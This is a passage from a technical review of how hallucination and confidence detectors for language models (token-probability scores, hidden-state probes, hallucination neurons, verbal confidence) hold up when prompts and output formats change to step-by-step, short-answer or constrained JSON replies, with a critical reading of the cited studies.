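4. The confidence score is the average probability of the keywords, weighted by importance.

If keyword $j$ has probability $p_j$ and importance $t_j$, the score is

$$c=\frac{\sum_j t_j\,p_j}{\sum_j t_j}.$$

In the Matthau example, the model might give the title a probability of 0.3 when it first appears in the reasoning and 0.95 when it reappears as the answer. A score based only on the answer would be 0.95. Suppose the keywords are the title at its first appearance, with importance 10, and "westerns", with probability 0.9 and importance 4. The weighted score is then (10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.9)/14, or 0.47. The method can thus capture the model's earlier uncertainty about the title, provided that the extraction picks up the first mention.

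Zhang and Zhang tested it with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B on two datasets of questions that require combining facts and three of arithmetic problems. They compared five existing scores with versions that use the keywords or the reasoning steps, including self-evaluation prompts that show the model this material. All 50 AUROCs improved, by 0.059 on average according to the paper. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the AUROC of the average token probability rose from 0.532 to 0.636.

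The gains are real, but they start from a low baseline. The best result was 0.700, and 41 of the 50 results remained below 0.65, so the repaired scores would still miss many errors or raise many false alarms. The results also don't compare direct-answer prompts with step-by-step ones, so they cannot show how much of the loss from step-by-step prompting the method recovers. The method also relies on the model to choose and rate its own keywords, and a confused model can make further errors there.

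*Recurrent Confidence Chain* (2026) uses a similar idea but doesn't ask the model for keywords. It builds a sequence of token probabilities for each reasoning step, uses the attention between consecutive steps to measure how strongly their tokens are related, and filters out tokens with low attention weights. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) has the model review its own reasoning before stating its confidence. Sometimes the model finds a flaw and lowers its confidence, but the same reasoning can persuade it that its answer is right.

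*ChainUQ* (2026) assesses the conclusion and the reasoning separately, whereas a single average mixes them. One component estimates confidence in the conclusion from the hidden states, using a mask that marks the conclusion's tokens. Another adjusts that estimate using evidence about whether the chain of reasoning is consistent. The method needs only one reply and no change to the language model, but unlike the eight detectors, its estimator has to be trained on examples.

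## Trained detectors that read hidden states when the prompt changes

Cheng and colleagues left trained probes out of their comparison of direct and step-by-step prompts. Probes need separate treatment anyway, because each one is fitted to replies in a particular format. When the prompt changes, a team can label new replies and fit a new probe, or it can keep the old one. If a new probe works well, the hidden states still carry information about correctness under the new prompt. The old probe may fail even then, and an application is still running it just after someone edits the prompt. Much of the evidence that seems to be about old probes comes from tests of new ones.

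### Choosing a layer and a token

For each token position they consider, Orgad and colleagues fit a linear classifier at every layer and keep the layer that does best on validation data. Each finished probe is a set of weights for one model, one layer and one position.

The signal was strong right after the prompt, before the model had written anything. It weakened as the reply went on, peaked at the answer span and rose again towards the end. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, a probe on the last token of the question had an AUROC of 0.76, which beat a probe on the last token of the reply but did not beat one on the answer span. Probing the end of the question is appealing when formats vary, because the layout of the reply cannot affect the hidden state there. However, such a probe effectively scores the question, so a right answer and a wrong answer sampled from the same prompt get the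 same score.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) follows up on this work by blocking the flow of information from the question's key words. It aims to separate a truth signal that depends on the question from one that the answer carries by itself. If both exist, a new format could weaken one and leave the other intact.

Software must find the answer span before a probe can read it. Orgad and colleagues define the span as the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, but in practice they have an instruction-tuned model extract it, guided by a few examples. A new format can therefore break the extraction as well as the probe. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that scores every token, so no single token has to be chosen in advance. Each name, date or citation gets the highest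 score of any token in it. Only part of an entity may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so the training loss rewards a single high score within a wrong entity and penalises any high score within a right one.

The best layer to probe depends on the task. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using true and false statements that the models read rather than wrote. In Llama-3.1-8B, true and false statements about which country a city is in became separable in the early to middle layers, while arithmetic equations became separable much later. At layers 4 to 10, a probe fitted on plain statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", meaning it almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true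 than true ones. By the middle layers, a probe fitted on plain statements worked on both plain and negated ones.

A probe can learn the format of its training examples along with their correctness. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model would solve a programming task. A probe could therefore score well by tracking length, and a longer prompt template would then shift all its scores. The paper's remedy is to regress each of the hidden state's 2,560 dimensions on prompt length and keep only the part that length does not explain. This removes only the linear effect of length.

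Two studies of lie detection, a related problem, suggest how much the training text matters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) started with a probe that performed close to chance when models played characters who state falsehoods. Reading the token that ends the model's turn, instead of the last token of the statement, improved the probe markedly, and putting the training statements into the chat format improved it further. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) varied four design choices for deception probes on Gemma-2-9B. The pair of honest and deceptive instructions used in training accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. The 0.6% figure does not contradict Orgad and colleagues, because the study compared groups of tokens to aggregate, such as the first ten or all but the last five, and none of these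 groups isolated the answer.

### How a new format can break an old probe

Suppose that under format $f$ the hidden states of correct answers are centred on a vector $\mu_f$ and those of wrong answers on $\mu_f+d_f$. A probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$ then gives average scores (before conversion to a probability) of

$$w\cdot\mu_f+b \quad\text{for correct answers},\qquad w\cdot\mu_f+b+w\cdot d_f \quad\text{for wrong ones}.$$

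A new format can change $\mu_f$, which moves all the scores together, or $d_f$, which changes the gap between right and wrong.

Suppose the scores for correct and wrong answers are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 2 higher on average. The AUROC is 0.92, and a threshold halfway between the averages catches 84% of wrong answers and flags 16% of correct ones. If the new format adds 2 to every score, the AUROC is still 0.92, but the same threshold now flags 84% of correct answers. If instead the new $d_f$ has the same length but lies at 60 degrees to the old one, and the noise is equal in all directions, the gap between the averages halves and the AUROC falls to 0.76. At 90 degrees the AUROC is 0.5, and at larger angles the probe tends to score correct answers higher than wrong ones.

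Fitting a new probe repairs both kinds of damage, as long as the new $d_f$ is large enough relative to the noise. Recentring, which subtracts the average hidden state of the new format, repairs only the shift. It requires a batch of new replies but no labels. If the share of wrong answers has also changed, the average moves with it, and recentring will remove part of a real difference.

### Hallucination neurons under two prompts

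*H-Neurons* (2025) introduced a sparse probe that predicts hallucination from the activity of a small set of individual neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, applied the method to five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code. Each model answered the questions once with a direct prompt and once with a prompt to "think step by step".

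The feature for neuron $j$ is $a_j\lVert w_j\rVert$, its activation times the length of the weight vector through which it affects the hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 features (the paper gives 917,000, twice the product of its own layer and neuron counts). A logistic regression with an L1 penalty selects the useful features by setting the weights of most others to exactly zero. Vaddi and Vaddi fitted a separate classifier for every combination of model, domain and prompt, and tested it on held-out questions from the same combination.

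The mean AUROC was 0.783 with direct prompts and 0.806 with CoT. Switching from direct prompts to CoT raised the AUROC in 18 of the 30 pairs of model and domain, lowered it in 6, and left it unchanged in 6. The biggest changes were on general questions, including a rise from 0.824 to 0.995 for Mistral-7B and a fall from 0.805 to 0.698 for Llama-3.1-8B.

These figures look less solid given the paper's robustness checks, which include two more estimates for each classifier. Both estimates show an improvement from CoT in only 14 of the 24 pairs.

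| Direct → CoT | Main result | Bootstrap estimate | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, general | 0.824 → 0.995 | 0.850 → 0.958 | 0.808 → 0.963 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, general | 0.902 → 0.993 | 0.904 → 0.980 | 0.912 → 0.988 |
| Nemotron-4B, general | 0.876 → 0.982 | 0.919 → 0.973 | 0.888 → 0.973 |
| Llama, general | 0.805 → 0.698 | 0.839 → 0.756 | 0.865 → 0.756 |
| Mistral, moral | 0.818 → 0.898 | 0.872 → 0.768 | 0.839 → 0.829 |
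| Mistral, science | 0.929 → 0.823 | 0.865 → 0.871 | 0.921 → 0.917 |
| Qwen-3B, science | 0.662 → 0.702 | 0.783 → 0.607 | 0.763 → 0.692 |
| Pairs that rose / fell | 18 / 6 | 14 / 10 | 14 / 10 |

The average gain over the 24 pairs is 0.029 in the main results and 0.009 in the bootstrap estimates. A bootstrap resamples the test set, so its average should be close to the original value. For Llama on finance, however, the main result of 0.890 is above the bootstrap interval of 0.529 to 0.777. The main results and the bootstrap estimates presumably come from different splits of the data.

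Small test sets make such discrepancies likely. The largest had 264 answers and the smallest, for Llama on moral questions, had 26. The 95% interval for that smallest set under the direct prompt is 0.544 to 0.935. The large changes on general questions recur in all three columns and are probably real, at least for these data. But an AUROC of 0.995 for factual errors is surprisingly high, given that the best probe of Orgad and colleagues reached 0.85 for a Mistral model on the same dataset. If string matching marked some correct answers as wrong because of how the model phrased them, the classifier could have scored well by recognising the phrasing.

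The six identical pairs are also puzzling. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute them to the model giving the same answers under both prompts. But a neuron's activation depends on all the preceding text, including the prompt, so the same answer after a different prompt should still give slightly different features. They label these cases "response caching", and reused results seem the likelier cause. They also do not say which token they took the activations from, an important omission because one of the prompts can lead the model to write a paragraph of reasoning before the answer.

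For an application, the larger gap is that Vaddi and Vaddi tested every classifier under the prompt it was fitted for, and did not report how well a classifier fitted on direct answers works on CoT replies. The mean of 0.806 is compatible with that classifier either still working perfectly on CoT replies or dropping to chance.

They do argue that CoT reorganises the signal across different neurons, which would make the old classifier less reliable. Their evidence is that the number of selected neurons changes, for example from 131 to 55 for Nemotron and from 71 to 171 for Phi on general questions. But the selection is unstable even when the prompt stays the same. When they refitted each classifier with different random seeds, the Jaccard similarity of the selected sets (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged 0.467. At that similarity, two runs that each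 select 100 neurons would share about 64.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) gives a reason for this. The L1 penalty selects from clusters of correlated neurons, so a selected neuron may only represent its cluster. The number of selected neurons also depends on the strength of the penalty, which cross-validation chose separately for each classifier. Showing that CoT moves the signal would require clearly lower overlap between prompts than between seeds.

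Vaddi and Vaddi reused classifiers unchanged across domains, using only direct prompts. Mean AUROC fell from 0.783 to 0.563, with a drop of at least 0.16 for every model. Some classifiers ranked answers backwards, including one trained on Nemotron's code answers, which had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions.

Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as evidence that each domain has its own hallucination neurons, but the domains also differ in answer format. General questions are answered in free text, law and science questions with one of several options, finance questions with one of three classes, and moral judgement and code questions with yes or no. Transfer was best between the two multiple-choice sets, from law to science (0.698) and back (0.722). Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that law and science share a style of reasoning. A shared answer format would explain the result just as well, although the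 two yes-or-no sets did not transfer to each other (0.530 and 0.508). Differences in format may therefore cause part of the drop between domains, but we cannot tell from this study how much.

### Altered wording and refitted probes

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) also refitted their probes. They wanted to know whether the model's representation of truth survives superficial changes to the text, so they trained and tested each probe on the altered text. The changes included typos, punctuation noise, unusual word order, negation and translation into French or Spanish. They tested ten models with up to 70 billion parameters.

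For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods (a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True)) separated simple true and false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96 before any alteration. AUROC then fell as the text became less probable to the model, fastest for P(True). Translation lowered AUROC more than its effect on probability would predict. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had the steepest decline of the models compared, so size alone does not seem to help. The alterations are mostly artificial, and none of them asks for a different output format. Still, the results show a limit to refitting, because new labels cannot recover information that the hidden states no longer contain in a usable form.

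Negation is the clearest example of why results from refitted probes and unchanged probes need separating. Haller and colleagues' refitted neural network separated true from false negated statements as well as it did the originals, so the hidden states still contained the information. They cite earlier work in which probes of the same kind, fitted on plain statements and left unchanged, failed on negated ones because they read that information incorrectly. The early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues failed in the same way.

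### Old probes on new formats

Obeso and colleagues come closest to testing the change that most applications make. They fitted linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on short trivia answers or on long factual replies, then tested each probe on both. On short answers, the probes fitted on long replies came within 0.05 AUROC of those fitted on short ones. On long replies, the probes fitted on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than those fitted on long ones, and adding more short training examples did not close the gap. This is inconvenient because short answers take much less work to label.

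The questions changed along with the length, so topic may account for some of the loss. The labels are also noisy. A language model with web search produced them, and in a test with planted errors it found 81% of the errors and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities as errors.

Probes fitted on a mixture of short and long factual replies were also tested, without refitting, on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The linear probes had an AUROC of 0.845 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.864 for Llama-3.3-70B, while semantic entropy had 0.852 and 0.793. This is the best evidence that a probe can remain useful on step-by-step text without refitting. However, there was no probe fitted on mathematics for comparison, so we can't tell how much performance was lost in the transfer. Each solution was also scored by its highest-scoring token, and that maximum tends to grow with length. If longer solutions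 are wrong more often, length alone would account for some of the probes' AUROC.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, isolated the effect of where a falsehood appears. They turned 5,202 true and false statements into scripted conversations, some ending with the statement and others continuing with small talk. They ran the conversations through two models with about 8 billion parameters and recorded the hidden state of the last token. Probes fitted on bare statements worked well on short conversations that ended with the statement but very poorly on the longer ones. Fitting the probes on a short conversation instead did not solve the problem.

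The small talk plays the same role as the sentence about an Academy Award after *The Indian Fighter* in the earlier example. One remedy is to read the answer span. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens instead ended every conversation with the same phrase, which asked the model whether the conversation contained any lies. This greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations but slightly worsened results among some of the short formats. Even an unrelated phrase asking the model to count letters worked better than no phrase, so part of the benefit comes from giving the probe the same kind of token to read every time.

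Poulis and colleagues tested the opposite change, adding an instruction before the text. They fitted probes on bare statements and applied them to the same statements after "Is the following correct?". For simple facts about cities, probes fitted with and without the instruction pointed in almost perpendicular directions, and AUROC fell sharply at certain layers. For statements that required counting cities, AUROC fell substantially across all layers. It fell less for arithmetic. The results were consistent when the prompt ended with a full stop instead of a colon, so the difference in the last token does not explain them.

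An old probe can still work when its direction is perpendicular to a new probe's, if true and false statements differ along several dimensions of the hidden state and each probe uses a different one. This is probably why AUROC for simple facts fell only at some layers. Probes fitted under different instructions were also closely aligned with one another. That agrees with the finding about closing phrases and suggests a practical design in which the detector appends one fixed question to every reply and reads the hidden state after it. This requires an extra pass through the model. Neither study used answers that the model had generated itself, so the design still needs to be tested on real replies.

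Experiments that move probes between datasets are less informative about format, because the task changes too. Orgad and colleagues tested probes across ten datasets, and most had an AUROC above 0.5 on unfamiliar data. However, the probes rarely beat a score computed from the token probabilities of the answer span, except between tasks that need similar skills. The evaluation also counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, which hides any probe whose predictions reversed on the new data. Cheng and colleagues' tables probably hide such reversals too.

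*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found that probes did not transfer between summarisation and similar tasks. It did not establish whether the probes had overfitted or whether there was no consistent signal to find. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compared datasets whose answers averaged 2.1 and 37.5 words. In its plots of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states, more and less correct answers move closer together as the training data become less like the test data.

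Training a probe on more varied examples may help it work across output formats. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have both general and task-specific truth directions. It found that training on several domains together can recover a general direction even when probes trained on one domain do not transfer to another. By analogy, a probe trained on direct answers, JSON and reasoning might find a direction that does not depend on format, but these experiments did not vary the format.

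### The threshold of an old probe

None of these experiments shows that an old threshold keeps working, since most of them rely on AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens report accuracy, which does, but they recentred the hidden states separately for each format and topic. They warn that their probe therefore can't be applied directly to a single new conversation.

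*Grounding Probes* (2026) uses probes that read the hidden states of a separate "observer" model to detect claims that a source document does not support. On the question-answering part of another benchmark, the probes still reached AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943, but the default threshold fit less well than on the original data. The paper concludes that an application with a different base rate must set its own threshold.

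### Which results apply to an unchanged detector

The table sorts the main results by what the researchers did to the probe after the change.

| Study | What changed | Probe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Direct prompt to CoT | Refitted | Mean AUROC 0.783 → 0.806 |
| Haller and colleagues | Typos, word order, translation | Refitted | Falls from at least 0.96 on simple statements |
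| Ichmoukhamedov and Martens | Small talk after the falsehood | Same direction, recentred | Poor, much better with a fixed closing phrase |
| Poulis and colleagues | Instruction before a statement | Same direction | Falls at some layers for simple facts, throughout for counting |
| Obeso and colleagues | Short answers to long replies | Unchanged | About 0.10 below a probe fitted on long replies |
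| Obeso and colleagues | Long replies to short answers | Unchanged | Less than 0.05 below a probe fitted on short answers |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Domain, and often answer format | Unchanged | Mean AUROC 0.783 → 0.563 |

The results for refitted probes can help a team judge whether collecting new labels is likely to be worthwhile. For a probe that stays in place, the other rows are more relevant, and they give reason to distrust it until someone has tested it on the new replies. The comparison needed to settle the matter for CoT is still missing. It would put the same questions to one model under both prompts, then score the CoT replies with two probes, one fitted on direct answers and one fitted on CoT replies. The difference between the two AUROCs would be the AUROC lost by keeping the old probe.

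## Prompts that ask for short or structured answers

Many applications need a short phrase, the letter of an option or a JSON record instead of step-by-step reasoning. In the clearest controlled test of short-answer prompting, hallucination detection got worse on two datasets and better on one, even though there was less text around the answer to dilute scores such as perplexity.

### Showing the model examples of short answers

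Hu, Zhang and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.2-3B in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*. Their ordinary prompt already asked for "a short phrase". The few-shot version added ten examples with short answers each for TriviaQA and NQ-Open (questions that people typed into a search engine), and five for SQuAD. The SQuAD prompt also told the model to use the exact words of the passage. GPT-5-mini labeled the answers for correctness.

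The comparison includes four scores not described so far. Degree of uncertainty measures how closely the sampled answers are connected in meaning. Sequence probability is the probability of the whole answer, not divided by its length. Mean token entropy averages the entropy of the next-token distribution over the answer, and predictive entropy estimates the entropy of whole answers from their log-probabilities. The table gives AUROC with the ordinary prompt and then with the examples.

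| Detector | NQ-Open | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.701 → 0.675 | 0.815 → 0.807 | 0.715 → 0.767 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.742 → 0.727 | 0.859 → 0.852 | 0.677 → 0.710 |
| Degree of uncertainty | 0.737 → 0.725 | 0.863 → 0.841 | 0.713 → 0.765 |
| Sequence probability | 0.698 → 0.626 | 0.815 → 0.800 | 0.697 → 0.744 |
| Perplexity | 0.726 → 0.702 | 0.833 → 0.778 | 0.643 → 0.746 |
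| Mean token entropy | 0.730 → 0.701 | 0.846 → 0.780 | 0.638 → 0.770 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.665 → 0.625 | 0.782 → 0.689 | 0.681 → 0.740 |

All seven detectors lost AUROC on NQ-Open and TriviaQA and gained on SQuAD, but some of the changes are within the noise. On TriviaQA, the three detectors that compare samples fell by about 0.02 or less, no more than their scores varied between random seeds. On SQuAD, the model got only about one answer in ten wrong, so each AUROC depends on roughly 200 errors and has a standard error of about 0.02. Perplexity and mean token entropy rose by much more than that.

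Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the spread of answer lengths rather than their average. The next table gives the mean length in tokens, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last column shows the same model after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

| Dataset | Ordinary prompt | With examples | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 11.9 (5.0) | 10.9 (9.0) | 5.3 (1.8) |
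| TriviaQA | 7.1 (4.3) | 5.9 (4.4) | 4.7 (1.6) |
| SQuAD | 9.3 (4.7) | 4.2 (2.4) | 6.0 (2.9) |

With the examples, the spread fell and detection improved only on SQuAD, where the answers are spans of the passage. Fine-tuning reduced the spread on all three datasets.

The data don't separate the spread of answer lengths from their mean as cleanly as this suggests. The examples cut the mean length by 55% on SQuAD but by only 8% on NQ-Open and 17% on TriviaQA, so an explanation based on mean length would predict much the same results. On NQ-Open, the longest answer also had 20 tokens with the ordinary prompt and 39 with the examples. If a generation limit cut off the ordinary answers at 20 tokens, that would explain part of the difference in spread.

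The standard deviation is also taken over answers to different questions, whereas semantic entropy depends on repeated answers to one question. Ten sampled answers to the same question could name four different cities, each two tokens long, and so disagree a lot without varying in length. A model could also give the same answer every time it is asked a particular question, while its answers to different questions vary widely in length.

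The spread in answer length across questions should directly affect sequence probability. With the examples, a quarter of the NQ-Open answers had at most 3 tokens and a quarter had at least 16. Suppose a wrong 3-token answer has an average surprise of 0.5 per token and a correct 16-token answer has 0.2. Their totals are 1.5 and 3.2, so the correct answer looks more suspicious. This may be why sequence probability lost more than any other detector on NQ-Open. The spread cannot explain the largest loss on TriviaQA, where predictive entropy lost 0.093 although the spread hardly changed.

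The few-shot test used only one model, with 3 billion parameters, so even the direction of the effect needs testing on other models. Its best-supported finding is that a prompt for shorter answers can weaken every detector in a set.

### Fine-tuning as a comparison

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B on short answers, using LoRA and two related methods. Accuracy rose by at most about 6 percentage points, but the average AUROC of SelfCheckGPT for Qwen on SQuAD rose by 0.142. For Llama, the average AUROC of semantic entropy rose by 0.046 on NQ-Open and 0.049 on TriviaQA, the datasets on which the few-shot prompt had lowered it. Some individual results are unstable. For example, one of the three methods raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama on NQ-Open by 0.058, with a standard deviation of 0.058 over three seeds.

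Training all the weights produced similar results. The three detectors that compare samples improved for all nine pairs of model and dataset, but mean token entropy became a worse detector for three of the pairs. So a new answer style doesn't help every detector, even when it comes from training.

Linear probes on the fine-tuned models' hidden states gave mixed results. With the three LoRA-type methods, the best probe's AUROC rose in all nine cases on TriviaQA and fell in all nine on NQ-Open. For example, with LoRA, Llama's probe rose from 0.809 to 0.864 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.753 to 0.722 on NQ-Open. On SQuAD, AUROC rose for Llama and Qwen and fell for Mistral. The other detectors' gains therefore seem to come from how the model words and samples its answers rather than from a clearer representation of correctness.

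### Probabilities when the format forbids most tokens

Multiple-choice questions and JSON often come with constrained decoding, in which software prevents the model from writing any token that would break the format. Let $p(t\mid h)$ be the model's probability for token $t$ after the text $h$, and let $A(h)$ be the set of permitted tokens. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero. What remains adds up to

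$$\alpha(h)=\sum_{a\in A(h)}p(a\mid h),$$

which Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call the feasible mass. Dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one again:

$$q(t\mid h)=\frac{p(t\mid h)}{\alpha(h)}\quad\text{for } t\in A(h).$$

The division preserves the ratio between any two permitted tokens, but it raises the probability of each unless $\alpha$ is 1. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.02 and all the options together 0.03. With the other tokens excluded, B has a probability of 0.02/0.03, or about 0.67. On another question, B might have 0.60 out of a total of 0.90, which is also about 0.67. A detector that uses only the renormalised probability gives both answers the same score.

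The missing 97% matters if it was on the first word of "None of these is correct", but not if it was on "The", as the start of "The answer is B". Using the unadjusted 0.02 would handle the first case, but it would also penalise every answer that the model tends to introduce with a few words. It would be better to record $\alpha$ alongside $q$, and to put an opening such as "Answer:" in the prompt before measuring either. If $\alpha$ is still small after that, a preamble is a less likely explanation.

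Renormalisation can make a model look either more or less certain overall. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) found consistently lower entropy under constrained decoding in a task where models recommend software services. But if a model gives "The" a probability of 0.97 and each of three options 0.01, excluding "The" raises the entropy from 0.17 to 1.10 nats.

When the answer has several tokens, the division can also change which answers are most likely. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes three binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the format requires exactly one 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 are equally likely under the model. Constrained decoding permits both digits at the first step, so half of the replies begin with 1 and must continue as 100, while 001 and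 010 each make up a quarter. In general, as *AdapTrack* (2025) shows, the feasible mass depends on the preceding tokens and doesn't cancel when one compares two valid replies.

This affects consistency-based detectors even though they don't take probabilities as input. In the example, the share of samples that match the most common answer rises from a third to a half only because the format changed.

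One remedy for probability scores is to generate the reply under the constraint, then run the model over the finished text again without the constraint. *Native Association* (2026) does this for a model that reads images, including players' shirt numbers. The second pass recovers each token's full-vocabulary probability and takes about 10% of the generation time. A field's confidence is then the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. For the first question above, this method would give 0.02 instead of 0.67, so the problem with preambles remains for the first token of a reply. The problem should be smaller inside a JSON record, where the preceding text already makes a value likely to come next.

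### Brackets, field names and the answer's own tokens

In the earlier JSON example, the title took up 4 of the record's 20 tokens. If the software records the renormalised probabilities, each forced bracket or field name has a probability of 1 and adds no surprise. A wrong title with an average surprise of 1.5 per token then gives the record a score of 6/20, or 0.30, and a right one with 0.5 gives 0.10. The record with the wrong title still scores higher, but a threshold of 1.0 set on bare titles would flag neither record.

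The ranking of right and wrong titles can also change if records differ in length. A wrong title in a 60-token record scores 0.10, the same as a right title in a 20-token one. Full-vocabulary probabilities add another source of noise because they partly depend on how likely the model is to write JSON at all. If the opening brace has a probability of 0.5 in one reply and 0.01 in another, that alone makes their 20-token averages differ by 0.196, nearly as much as the 0.20 gap between a right and a wrong title.

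Scoring only the answer's tokens avoids most of this. *The First Token Knows* (2026) uses only one token, the first that carries content after whitespace, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". The score is one minus the entropy over the 100 most probable tokens at that position, with the entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On a JSON record, the software would also need to skip the field names. One token may still be too little. For example, *The Indian Fighter* and *The Kentuckian* both begin with "The", so a model could give the two titles similar probabilities and still have almost no uncertainty about the first token.

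If the possible answers are known in advance, software can identify which tokens distinguish them. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, arrange the labels of a classification task as a tree. The labels "very positive" and "very negative" share a first token, so the tree branches at the second. The paper's decision-only scores use the tokens where the tree branches and skip those that the format forces.

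The choice matters because a plain average favours labels with many predictable tokens. Suppose one label is a single token with a log-probability of −1.0, and another begins with a token at −1.2 followed by three that are nearly certain. The first label is more probable, but the second has the higher average, at about −0.3. In Cook and Song's constrained JSON condition, mean accuracy was 0.681 when averaging over all tokens and 0.715 when averaging over only the decision tokens. For Gemma 4 E4B, the figures were 0.508 and 0.713. Mean AUROC differed by less than 0.01 between the two methods, so in this experiment the extra tokens harmed the choice of label more than the ranking of answers.

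### Confidence in plain text, JSON and option letters

Few studies test detectors directly on structured output. The closest comparison is by Cook and Song, who tested eleven open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on five classification datasets with 3 to 151 labels. The averages below exclude the two smallest Llama models. The probability-tree score multiplies the renormalised probabilities at each branch of the label tree.

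| Output format | Confidence score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Agreement of ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Plain text | P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Constrained text | Probability tree | 0.723 | 0.763 | 0.223 |
| Constrained JSON | Probability tree | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.222 |
| Constrained letter | Letter's probability | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 |
| Constrained letter in JSON | Letter's probability | 0.683 | 0.766 | 0.247 |
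| JSON | Percentage stated before the label | 0.719 | 0.618 | 0.217 |
| JSON | Percentage stated after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| JSON | One of five verbal levels, after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 |

On average, switching from constrained text to constrained JSON hardly affected how well the probability tree ranked the answers. This is encouraging for a detector that reads only the tokens that decide the answer. But individual models varied more, with AUROC falling from 0.774 to 0.727 for Qwen3 14B and rising from 0.720 to 0.744 for Gemma 4 E2B.

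Replacing the labels with letters also preserved the AUROC, but it raised the share of wrong answers from about 28% to 33%. For Qwen3 8B, accuracy dropped from 0.706 to 0.616. A team that switched to letters and looked only at AUROC would miss this change in the base rate, which affects how much it can trust an unflagged answer.

The low score for sampling doesn't show that consistency-based detectors fail on short answers in general, because Cook and Song tested only a temperature of 0.5. At that temperature, a model that chooses from a fixed list of labels will often pick the same one ten times, so many right and wrong answers tie at full agreement.

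The comparison provides limited evidence about hallucination. It used only one prompt per method, so a difference between formats may partly reflect the wording. The models were also classifying texts they were given, a task where uncertainty tends to come from ambiguous categories rather than missing knowledge. No comparable experiment seems to have tested semantic entropy, EigenScore or trained probes on the same factual questions answered in both prose and JSON.

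### Asking for confidence as a JSON field

A confidence field is the easiest detector to add to a structured reply, but it ranked answers much less well than the token probabilities did. For all nine models in the averages, AUROC was higher when the confidence came after the label, with the largest gain for Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.545 to 0.681. This is probably because a model that states its confidence first has not yet written the answer it is supposed to assess, so the order of the fields changes what the detector measures.

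The verbal levels had one of the lowest ECEs in the table but a poor AUROC. A low ECE doesn't guarantee a good AUROC. For example, a detector that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy, would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

Stated percentages are often close to such a constant. Dai and Wang's *Beyond 0–100* (2026) found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of replies on the usual scale in experiments with six main models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results in which models of 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked simply for a percentage. If a model outputs 95 for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and 70 for the rest, its AUROC is 0.5 + (0.20 − 0.05)/2 = 0.575, and the only useful threshold catches a fifth of the errors.

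Cook and Song suggest that the five verbal levels ranked answers less well because the scale is so coarse. But a finer scale doesn't necessarily help. Dai and Wang found that confidence tracked correctness better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on one of 0 to 100. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that stated confidence changes with the wording of the request, though less so in larger models. A team that edits the scale or the wording of the request has therefore changed the detector, even if the question and answer stay the same.

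Software also has to extract the stated confidence from the reply. Cook and Song count a reply without a readable confidence as 100% confident. For such a reply, OpenHalDet's parser looks for the last isolated number and assigns 0.5 if it finds none. Under the rules Li and colleagues describe, a reply that mentioned the year 1955 and gave no confidence might count as fully confident, because the parser clips large values to 1. If a new format causes more parsing failures, these rules alone can change both AUROC and ECE.

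### How the format changes the answer

If the output format changes what the model answers, it also changes the errors a detector has to catch. Tam and colleagues compared free text with increasingly strict format requirements in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) and concluded that strict formats may hinder reasoning but can help classification. When a model first answered in free text and then converted the answer to the required format, it performed nearly the same as with free text alone.

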